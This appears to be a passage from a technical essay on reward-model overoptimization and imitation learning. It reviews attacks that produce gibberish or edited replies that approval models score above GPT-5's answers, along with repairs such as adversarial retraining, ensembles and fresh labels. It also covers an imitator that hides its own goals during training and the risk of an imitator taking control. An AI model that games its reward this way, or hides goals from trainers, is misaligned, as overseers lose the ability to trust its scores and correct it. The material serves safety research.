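Adv-RM's replies are still mostly readable because a language model writes them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces nonsense instead. A language model writes a reply, a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary turns it into nonsense, and the approval model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring nonsense more likely. The search needs neither a second approval model nor access to the target's internal workings.

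Zhang and colleagues attacked two approval models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well approval models rank replies. They tried two ways of scrambling the vocabulary and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 requests.

| Average score or success rate | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
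|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, first scrambling | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, second scrambling | 43.8 | 14.8 |
| Share of optimized gibberish scoring above GPT-5 | 97.6% and 100% | 97.9% and 92.9% |

In response to one request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a string of code fragments and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On average, the best attack outscored GPT-5 by 26 points. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The gibberish is almost a literal case of Turner's blackboard symbols.

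The approval models can detect most nonsense, since they scored random gibberish far below GPT-5's replies. Before training, the scrambled replies scored even lower on the Llama-based model, averaging −18. The patterns that fool the models are also easily disrupted. In one version of the attack, removing the last 256 of 2,048 tokens cut the average score from above 30 to about 7. Zhang and colleagues attacked each approval model separately and did not test whether gibberish that fools one also fools the other.

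This search maximized only the approval model's score, as training does for an approval maximizer. The main difference is that an ordinary policy starts from human-like text. It almost never writes pages of nonsense, and most nonsense scores badly anyway, so best-of-n would rarely sample high-scoring nonsense and reinforcement learning would rarely have any to reinforce. Ordinary training therefore seems to avoid these inputs because of its human-like starting point, with little help from the approval model's accuracy.

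A KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues left out, helps keep the policy near that human-like starting point. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, noted that approval models for language still gave gibberish high scores after researchers retrained them on fresh data, and that developers needed the penalty for this reason. So a human-like start may not be enough by itself.

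The three kinds of search produce replies that differ in how human they look. A person might well have written the over-formatted replies that came from over-optimization. A person could type Adv-RM's unpunctuated or repetitive answers but would rarely send them, and nobody would write the optimized gibberish. An imitator that samples from its predictions would therefore very rarely produce the worst of these replies. But people would also notice those replies at once, and developers could react. A bad reply that looked good to a human reader would be more dangerous, and neither attack was designed to find one.

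### Retraining on the replies that fooled the model

The obvious repair is to train the approval model on its mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary replies from the reference policy and labelled the ordinary reply as better in every pair. They added these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new approval model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the same attack stopped working. The repair needs no extra human labels, because the attack succeeds so often that the automatic label is usually right.

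Policies trained against the repaired model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained the usual way. In the gold-model test their best performance rose only slightly, so the repair mostly postpones the decline. It also tripled the compute required, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the approval model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar.

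The method finds errors through disagreement, so it also misses any reply that both approval models overrate. A model that resists one kind of search may still be open to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how far protection carries over from one kind of search to others. They took 100 requests for which an approval model with 3 billion parameters correctly preferred a good reply to three bad ones. They then edited the bad replies until the model scored them above the good one, examining 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates per attack.

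The table compares a standard approval model with one trained against several kinds of attack at once. It gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

| Type of edit | Standard model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and repeated, deleted or swapped words | 93% (98) | 63% (276) |
| Word swaps guided by the model's internal workings | 95% (94) | 65% (272) |
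| Swaps for words that plausibly fit the context | 99% (49) | 97% (83) |

Hardening made the first two attacks take almost three times as much work, but the third, plausible substitutions, remained nearly as successful as before, which is discouraging because it produces the most natural text. Training against only one attack protected even less evenly. A model trained only against swaps guided by its internal workings resisted them about as well as the fully hardened model did, but plausible substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time. Tamber and colleagues also found that weaker attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, so a low success rate is little evidence of robustness unless the attacker has searched hard.

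Hardening helped ordinary training slightly. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty against approval models with 8 billion parameters, and a language model judged the results. With the weaker of two penalties, the policy trained against a moderately hardened approval model won 46% of comparisons with the one trained against a standard approval model and lost 43%. Both policies clearly improved on the model they started from, and even the one trained against the standard approval model beat it in 56% of comparisons and lost in 39%. Tamber and colleagues did not report attacks on these larger approval models. But if the larger models are about as easy to fool as the small one, an approval model can fail almost every deliberate attack and still improve a policy under ordinary training.

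### Averaging several approval models, or trusting the lowest score

An *ensemble* is a set of approval models trained on the same task with different random seeds or different parts of the data. Averaging their scores cancels errors that the models do not share. If each model's error has variance E, and any two models' errors have correlation c, the average of k models has an error variance of

E × [c + (1 − c)/k]

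With E = 1 and c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, but no number of models can bring it below 0.5 because the shared part of the error remains.

Pessimistic scoring also uses disagreement among the models. One version subtracts the standard deviation of their scores from the average, and another takes the lowest score. Suppose five approval models score the earlier hypothetical action, which had a score of +8 and a true value of −10. Each model gives +8 if it is fooled and −10 if it is not.

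| Models fooled | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −6.4 | −13.6 | −10 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.8 | −8.0 | −10 |
| 4 of 5 | 4.4 | −2.8 | −10 |
| 5 of 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the models' ordinary errors are independent, the highest average score among 1,000 ordinary actions would be about 3.6. Averaging therefore lets the bad action win once it fools four of the five models. Using the lowest score rejects the action as long as at least one model gives it a low score, but it also rejects a good reply that one model underrates. No rule for combining the scores helps if the action fools all five.

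*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, proposed ensembles partly because developers cannot always afford larger approval models, which resist overoptimization better than small ones. Later work describes the gains from averaging the models' scores alone in those experiments as limited. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of another 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Bukharin and colleagues likewise read the early studies as showing that ensembles slow the problem without preventing it. In their tests, training was more stable with their repaired model than with an ensemble that averaged scores or one that subtracted the standard deviation.

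They also measured how closely disagreement correlates with the gold score. Among the reference policy's own replies, the correlation was almost zero (−0.05), so penalizing disagreement would mostly add noise. Among Adv-RM's replies it was −0.70, though part of that probably comes from the method, which selects replies that one approval model scores very low. Still, the pattern suggests that penalizing disagreement would do little in ordinary cases and more in extreme ones, so developers would want to apply the penalty only when disagreement is unusually large.

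The case for ensembles depends heavily on whether adversarial actions fool several models at once. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer between models, which is encouraging, but their Adv-RM search rewarded replies that fooled one model but not the other, so it was unlikely to find shared weaknesses. FAR.AI argues that adversarial inputs often transfer, and that an AI system could combine inputs aimed at different models into one. Training an approval maximizer on the ensemble's combined score would push it to find actions that fool the ensemble as a whole, and Bukharin and colleagues did not test that kind of search.

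### Fresh labels between rounds

Developers can also let the policy find the approval model's errors, then collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest replies and retrain the approval model on them. The approval model then has to be right only about the current policy's replies, and only until the next labels arrive. This is much easier than making it completely robust, but labels must arrive faster than the policy finds new errors. FAR.AI sees a significant risk that they won't, or that the policy will learn to fool the human labellers as well.

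Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a gold model supplying the labels. They used small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy, 70 or 160 million in the approval models, and 7 billion in the gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, however they combined the comparisons.

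Retraining the approval model on the comparisons from every round so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less. Averaging the approval models from successive rounds did no better than using the newest one. But with the larger approval models, averaging and taking the models' lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to retraining on all the data.

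The policy each round started from also made a large difference. Resetting to the reference policy every time was most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, Wolf and colleagues found that a policy that had already overoptimized could not recover, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. FAR.AI had proposed a similar reset in 2023, arguing that an approval model then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same trick. But each reset discards what the policy has learned.

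Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' untested formula for retraining also predicts shrinking gains, but it assumes that each round continues from the last policy, an approach that failed here. Even in the later rounds, the approval model's scores diverged from the gold model's again when the policy moved far from the reference. The new comparisons corrected the approval model mainly on the kinds of outputs they covered.

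Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy and its evaluator, retrained together for many rounds, may settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them. In Wolf's experiment, labels from a fixed gold model kept correcting the approval model. Human labellers who liked flattery would instead reinforce its preference for flattery in every round.

### Robust enough for which agent?

Strong evidence now supports the premise that approval models greatly overrate some actions. Deliberate searches found actions that leading models with 8 to 340 billion parameters overrated, and a new or longer search could still find errors in the repaired models. The evidence that an agent's search during ordinary training is strong enough to find such actions is much weaker. The over-optimized policies rarely wrote replies that passed the strict test, and training against easily fooled approval models still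 produced better chatbots.

This fits Shah's point that an approval model only has to withstand the particular agent it faces, but that agent's strength is hard to measure. Size is a poor guide, since the policy that fooled the 340-billion-parameter model started from a model with 8 billion. When the same starting model was trained in the ordinary way against the same target, people counted only 18% of its replies as failures. An approval model that is robust enough for a policy that drifts towards high scores can therefore be far too weak for one trained to find its mistakes.

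Attacks on Go programs show that a system can be much better at a task on average and still lose to a weaker opponent trained to beat it, which is another reason for caution about relying on a more capable judge. FAR.AI describes an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Hardening KataGo raised the training an attacker needed for decisive wins from about 0.3% of KataGo's own to 6%, a twentyfold increase but still a small fraction. The result does not tell us how a chatbot will behave, because a Go program is not an approval model and a game against an opponent differs from ordinary training.

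The attacking policies in these experiments learned by trial and error. A repair that makes their search three times as long would help much less against an agent like Turner's superintelligent child.

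## What an imitator's training rules out, and what it does not

An approval model's training doesn't limit how highly it can score an action unlike any in its data, so developers have to find its errors one by one. Imitation training does impose a limit, because an imitator that predicts people well can assign only a little probability to things people never do. This is the strongest argument for the premise that an imitator is under no pressure towards adversarial actions.

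### A cap on actions no human takes

Suppose that in some situation a human takes an action with probability h and the imitator takes it with probability q. Let δ be the total probability the imitator gives to actions the human never takes, which leaves 1 − δ for all the others. Then

KL(human ‖ imitator) = average of −ln(q/h) over the human's actions

≥ −ln(average of q/h) = −ln(1 − δ)

The second line holds because the curve −ln x bends upwards, so the average of −ln x is at least −ln of the average of x (Jensen's inequality). The average of q/h weights each action by h, so h cancels and leaves the sum of q over the human's actions, which is 1 − δ.

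If the divergence is 0.01 nats, then δ, the probability the imitator gives to actions no human takes, is at most 1 − e^−0.01, or about 1%. The same bound holds when δ and the divergence are averaged over many situations. The imitator's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it gives to actions no human takes has to come from actions humans do take, which makes its predictions of those worse.

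An approval model's scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. Even if they are perfect for every action a human would take, the model could give 10 million to the symbols on Turner's blackboard, since this doesn't lower any other score. Comparisons between human actions would never reveal the error, and an approval maximizer that found it would write the symbols every time. An imitator that wrongly gave its whole 1% to the same symbols would write them in one decision out of a hundred.

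The cap is less reassuring in practice because it applies to whole actions. A divergence of 0.01 nats per *token* adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token reply, which allows a δ of up to 95%. The next section covers how such errors build up.

Developers also can't measure the divergence directly. They measure the loss, the average of −ln p, which is the divergence plus the *entropy* of human behaviour, the part that comes from variation among people. In the earlier example of 100 people answering the South Africa question, the entropy is 0.375 nats, so a loss of 0.385 would mean a divergence of 0.01. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary conversation that precisely.

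Finally, the cap covers only actions that people never take. If people do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, an imitator with a divergence of 0.01 nats could do it as often as about once in 95 decisions.

### Situations the data do not cover

Training reduces the divergence averaged over the situations in the data. In a situation unlike any of those, the imitator could behave in any way without raising its training loss, so the cap no longer applies.

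*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why even an ideal imitator has this problem. The paper considers a Bayesian imitator, which weighs every hypothesis about the human that fits the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Suppose none of the recorded conversations took place during a national power cut. One hypothesis is that people behave much as usual in a power cut. Another is that people behave as usual until the first power cut, then do whatever maximizes some simple score. Both fit the data equally well, so the imitator can discount the second only for being more complicated. Each extra bit needed to describe the second hypothesis halves its weight, so with 20 extra bits it would still have about a millionth of the weight of the first.

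Data that included a power cut would rule out this hypothesis, but some other simple event would still be missing. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen increases extremely slowly. An imitator that samples its actions would rarely act on such a hypothesis, since one chance in a million is still small. Their main concern is an agent that searches for high rewards while staying close to an imitator, because the search can exploit these small probabilities. A later section discusses that design.

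The imitator might also have goals of its own and behave like a human only during training. Its divergence on the training data could then be close to zero. Cohen and Hutter consider a version of this argument in which part of a neural network pursues a goal and lets another part imitate humans, so that training will not change the goal. They reply that the scheming part would contribute nothing to the predictions except to allow their use, so training would tend to gradually remove it or repurpose it. This account of training is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

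The positive case for imitation is that an imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be easy to tell apart from a human. This case rests on two claims: no human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. The first claim is weak, because people may have failed to gain control only because they lacked the ability. The training data contain nobody with that much power, so an imitator that had it would be off-distribution. The second claim is stronger, because it relies on what people want rather than what they have been able to do.

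### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could also notice when it doesn't know what the human would do, and ask. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It hands the decision to the human with whatever probability is left over.

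Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the human accepting a meeting and 30% to declining it. Another assigns 60% to accepting and 40% to ignoring the invitation. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model assigns to it, which is 60% for accepting and zero for declining or ignoring. The other 40% of the time, it asks the human.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would have been very unlikely with the human in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit. The imitator asks the human for help less often over time. The result doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones, so it removes the main weakness of the cap. But the human must remain available indefinitely, and the imitator must start with a list of possible models that includes a correct one.

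They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent to choose from, and a client would leave if they saw strong evidence that someone other than the agent was choosing. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the full method requires far too much computation in realistic settings, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they lacked the tools to test it there.

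### A robot that cannot do what the human does

The cap is useful only if the divergence is small, which is impossible if the imitator can't do what the human does. *Against mimicry*, the Arbital essay in which Christiano described the copycat, gives an example. A human teaches a robot to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes 10 seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the human does.

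Christiano points out that by many natural definitions, the best imitation is to fail every time, even though the human would prefer slow stacking to failure.

KL(robot ‖ human) is an average over what the robot does. The human fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If a robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the human never does that.

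Ordinary imitation training uses KL(human ‖ robot), which averages over what the human does. The human usually stacks quickly and the robot never does, so this divergence is infinite whatever the robot does instead, and the training objective doesn't rank the robot's options. The table adds two other measures of imitation. One is the chance that the robot and the human do the same thing on a given attempt. The other is the accuracy of an ideal judge who sees one attempt and guesses who made it.

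| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot ‖ human) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Chance of doing the same thing | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Judge's accuracy | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

None of these measures favours the robot that always stacks the blocks.

In practice a neural network gives every action at least a tiny probability, and this breaks the tie in the second row in favor of the robot that almost always fails. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of stacking quickly. If it fails on all other attempts, KL(human ‖ robot) is about 12.9 nats. If it fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, the KL is about 13.1 nats. Stacking slowly doesn't reduce the KL because it never appears in the data.

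Christiano concludes that developers have no guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that they shouldn't want one. They want this robot to stack slowly and successfully, which the human never does. The robot's actual behaviour will depend on how it approximates an objective it can't meet.

He considers maximization a sensible response, and the only one researchers really understood at the time. For example, a person could rate how well each of the robot's actions reproduces the intended behaviour, and the robot could maximize the rating. This would solve the block-stacking problem, but if a learned model predicts the ratings, the robot becomes an approval maximizer.

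The purely physical mismatch in *Against mimicry* disappears if a human operates the robot by remote control, because the human is then just as slow as the robot. But a system can also fail to match its teacher because its network is too small, it has too little data or its training got stuck. Christiano later said in an online discussion that the essay was mostly motivated by agents that imitate an overseer with AI help. In his plans for reaching superhuman performance through imitation, each new system helps the overseer train the next one, so the overseer's behaviour becomes harder to copy with every round and may eventually exceed what the learner can represent. The objection is therefore weaker against an imitator of unaided people, whom a large model may be able to match closely.

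In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a similar failure in a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva, the model trained to tell the two players apart, may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI player then keeps trying to get stars and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human by other means.

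Christiano's remedy is the compromise described earlier, in which the human stops collecting stars and looks for a successful way of playing that the AI player can copy. He thinks researchers already do something like this informally when they choose tasks that their systems can imitate, and he doesn't expect the problem to become much harder as AI systems improve. But such a strategy could be difficult to find in a game with more complicated movements, and he suggests that the human may need AI assistants to find it.

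### Taking the most probable action

An imitator can also go wrong if its developers ask it for the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, as in the earlier example of an essay that repeats the word "good". The most probable outcome of a long process is often very unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point with independent random draws. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that happens only about once in 5 billion tries. Nearly every series has about 80 heads, and there are so many such series that each one is even less probable than 100 heads.

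Language models rarely search for the most probable complete text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step. *Beam search* extends several partial texts at each step and keeps the most probable ones. Both can miss the most probable text, because it may begin with a relatively improbable token.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program abandons a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it on a neural network that translated 2,169 sentences from English into German. A translation's BLEU score is higher the more closely it matches a human translation.

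| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The network's most probable translation was empty for over half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Searching slightly harder for probable translations improved the results, but a search that always found the most probable one made them much worse. This resembles overoptimization, with the imitator's own probabilities in place of an approval model's scores.

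Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the network's bias towards short translations. A larger network did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. When they made the program search only for translations as long as the human one, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search on the sentences they could test (37.9 BLEU against 37.0).

A better imitator would not necessarily solve the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine that a scientific paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, but that a small fraction of the training examples are one of ten bad texts. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text will be the most probable output unless fewer than about 8 in 10^30 examples are bad. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect imitator will write a bad text once in a trillion times if it samples, but every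 time if it searches for the most probable text. The cap on non-human actions doesn't prevent this, because the bad texts are in the training data.

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable replies of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA and two versions of it trained to follow instructions. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 requests with the original model, and for 16% and 7.7% with the other two. The requests that still got empty replies were generally open-ended, with many good answers. Questions with a single factual answer usually got a reply that wasn't empty.

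Sampling, by contrast, reproduces common mistakes. If people misspell one word in ten, a perfect imitator that samples will average ten mistakes in a 100-word story, and only about one story in 38,000 will have none. The single most probable story would have no mistakes. Searching for the most probable output therefore protects against common, varied errors in the data, though sampling is the better protection when errors are rare and repetitive.

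### Loops in old and new language models

Even an inexact search can produce text that no human would write. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted how often the text ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row, and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step.

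| Source of the text | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Sampling without the least probable tokens | 0.36% | 13.1 |

GPT-2 assigned far higher probability to text from greedy decoding and beam search than to text written by people. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable, so a loop is hard to leave.

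Plain sampling avoided loops but often produced incoherent text. At each step, tens of thousands of tokens each had a very low probability, but their combined probability was too high. One continuation about stranded whales mentioned "umidauda", apparently an invented species. The cap limits this kind of non-human output but doesn't eliminate it. Holtzman and colleagues removed much of it by sampling only from the smallest set of most probable tokens that made up 95% of the total probability. This brought the perplexity close to the human level without bringing back many loops.

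Greedy decoding is still widely used, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of how language models choose their outputs. Researchers still disagree about why it leads to repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with explanations based on text-copying mechanisms that form inside the network during training.

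Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tried looped under greedy or near-greedy decoding. The rate was 76% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion from the same family. Several ordinary chat models looped very little, so the problem has become less severe in some systems but still exists.

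Some of the models were fairly pure imitators, because their developers had trained them to reproduce a larger model's reasoning. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped as rarely as the teacher. In one case, Pipis and colleagues had the teacher greedily continue the student's text from just before the student got stuck, and the teacher made substantial progress without looping.

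They explain part of the difference with a modern version of Christiano's mismatch. In their example, five paths lead from a junction in a maze. The teacher takes the correct path 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. The student can't work out which path is correct, so the best it can do is split the 70% equally, giving each path 14%. Its most probable action is therefore returning to the start, at 30%. Under greedy decoding it goes back every time and never leaves the loop, although the teacher's most probable action was to go forward.

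Sampling lets the student leave the loop, but 56% of the time it then takes one of the four wrong paths, which the teacher never takes. The cap does not prevent this, because the student's divergence from the teacher at the junction is 0.7 × ln 5, or about 1.1 nats, and a divergence of that size allows up to 68% of the student's probability to go to actions the teacher never takes.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on mazes of this kind. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. In a version where the teacher sometimes explored wrong paths, sampling raised the network's success rate to about 72%, but it took 67 steps on average, while a perfect imitator would have needed 25.

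## How an imitator's small errors grow over many steps

An imitator that predicts people almost perfectly at each step can still end up doing things no person would do, because each action affects the situation it faces next. Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver. Nearly every recorded image shows the car in the middle of its lane. On the road, the network steers slightly too far left, and the next image shows the car half a metre off centre. Few recorded images look like that, so the next prediction is less reliable and may take the car further left. If a wheel reaches the verge, the network has no examples of how to steer back, because the careful driver never drifted that far.

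### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average chance per step that the imitator chooses a different action from the human, measured in the situations that the *human* reaches. Then

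imitator's expected cost ≤ human's expected cost + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each slip affected only one step, it would be 0.1. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of steps each slip can affect.

The extra loss is largest when errors come early. An imitator with a 10% chance of error on the first step, and none afterwards, has an average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps. If that first error ruins the run, the imitator loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, for the full average loss of 10 steps per run. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, the extra loss is about half as large.

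| Steps (ε = 0.001) | Each slip costs one step | A slip at any step spoils the rest | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the human reaches. At 0.01 nats per step, 100 steps add up to 1 nat. The cap on non-human actions is then 1 − e^−1, so the imitator could have up to a 63% chance of doing something no human would do during the run.

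An imitator reaches that limit if it gives about 1% of its probability to non-human actions at every step. Another imitator could have the same divergence without ever taking a non-human action. For example, if people turn left and right equally often at a junction, an imitator that turns left 57% of the time also has a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Developers can't tell from the total which kind of error their imitator makes. The total also doesn't limit what the imitator does after its first non-human action.

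### DAgger: asking the human about the imitator's mistakes

One remedy is to collect data in the situations the imitator reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a version called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The human first demonstrates the task, and the imitator trains on the recordings. Then the imitator acts, and the human labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there. Developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the imitator and repeat. Retraining an approval model on new comparisons of the policy's latest replies applies the same idea.

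DAgger's bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to T only if the human could recover from the imitator's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that arise during training. If the human can always get the car back to the middle of the lane within three steps, u is about 3, and the bound is about 0.3 with the earlier numbers. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 10.

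Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With ordinary imitation, recording more human laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each using one lap of data, the kart never fell off.

In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that the program never demonstrated. More demonstrations did not help, but the DAgger imitator learned to get unstuck because its training data came to include those positions.

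Errors could not grow as much in a third test, which involved recognizing handwritten words. Each prediction depended on an image of the current letter and on the letter predicted just before it, so a mistake affected only a small part of the next input. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger needs a human who is available throughout training and can say what they would do while the imitator is in control. It also needs somewhere safe for a half-trained imitator to make mistakes, which is easy to provide for a simulated kart but not for a real car.

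### When longer runs are no harder to imitate

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved that ordinary imitation can avoid the quadratic growth without asking the human anything further. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for an imitator trained in the usual way, by minimizing −ln p. If developers have n recorded runs and N candidate imitators, one of which matches the human exactly, then with probability 1 − δ the trained imitator satisfies

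(distance between imitator and human)² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

The distance is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, applied to whole runs. If the quality of a run is a number from 0 to 1, the imitator's average quality falls short of the human's by no more than this distance. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.06. The formula does not include the number of steps, T, so the limit is the same for runs of 10 steps and runs of 10,000.

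This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error per step as given and ask what happens as runs get longer. Longer recordings contain more human actions to learn from, so if the same parameters control every step, the error per step can fall as T rises. A constant percentage shortfall also means a total loss that grows in proportion to T. If an agent can lose up to 1 point per step, a 6% shortfall is 6 points over 100 steps and 600 over 10,000.

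The assumption that one candidate matches the human exactly is much harder to accept. It fails for Christiano's block-stacking robot and for the student that could not work out its teacher's path through the maze. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it fails, training on −ln p can produce an imitator whose squared distance from the human grows in proportion to the length of the run. In some problems, the best available imitator has a squared distance of 0.0001, but the trained one could reach roughly 0.1 over 1,000 steps.

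They also prove that no training objective that sums a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth in general, including those used when a human answers questions during training. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. For a simple class of sequence models, they show that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth, under a standard assumption from cryptography. The 2024 result therefore does not apply to a language model too small to represent everything known by the people who wrote its training text.

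### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

The result also fails for most robots. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can choose exactly the one a person would have chosen, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. If the human always turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the imitator always turns it by 10.001, they never take the same action. The Hellinger distance between them is then as large as it can be, so the result gives no useful bound even though the error looks trivial.

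Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. An error that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, so a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre becomes 1.4 metres. Exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance would quickly die away if the imitator did nothing.

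The proof uses two systems that the imitator cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each system has an expert who keeps it stable, but either expert's way of acting would destabilize the other system. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation of either expert. An imitator that matches the recordings well must therefore destabilize one of the systems, where small errors then compound.

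In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random commands caused larger errors at first than the trained imitators made, but these errors did not build up. Both strategies eventually did better than every imitator.

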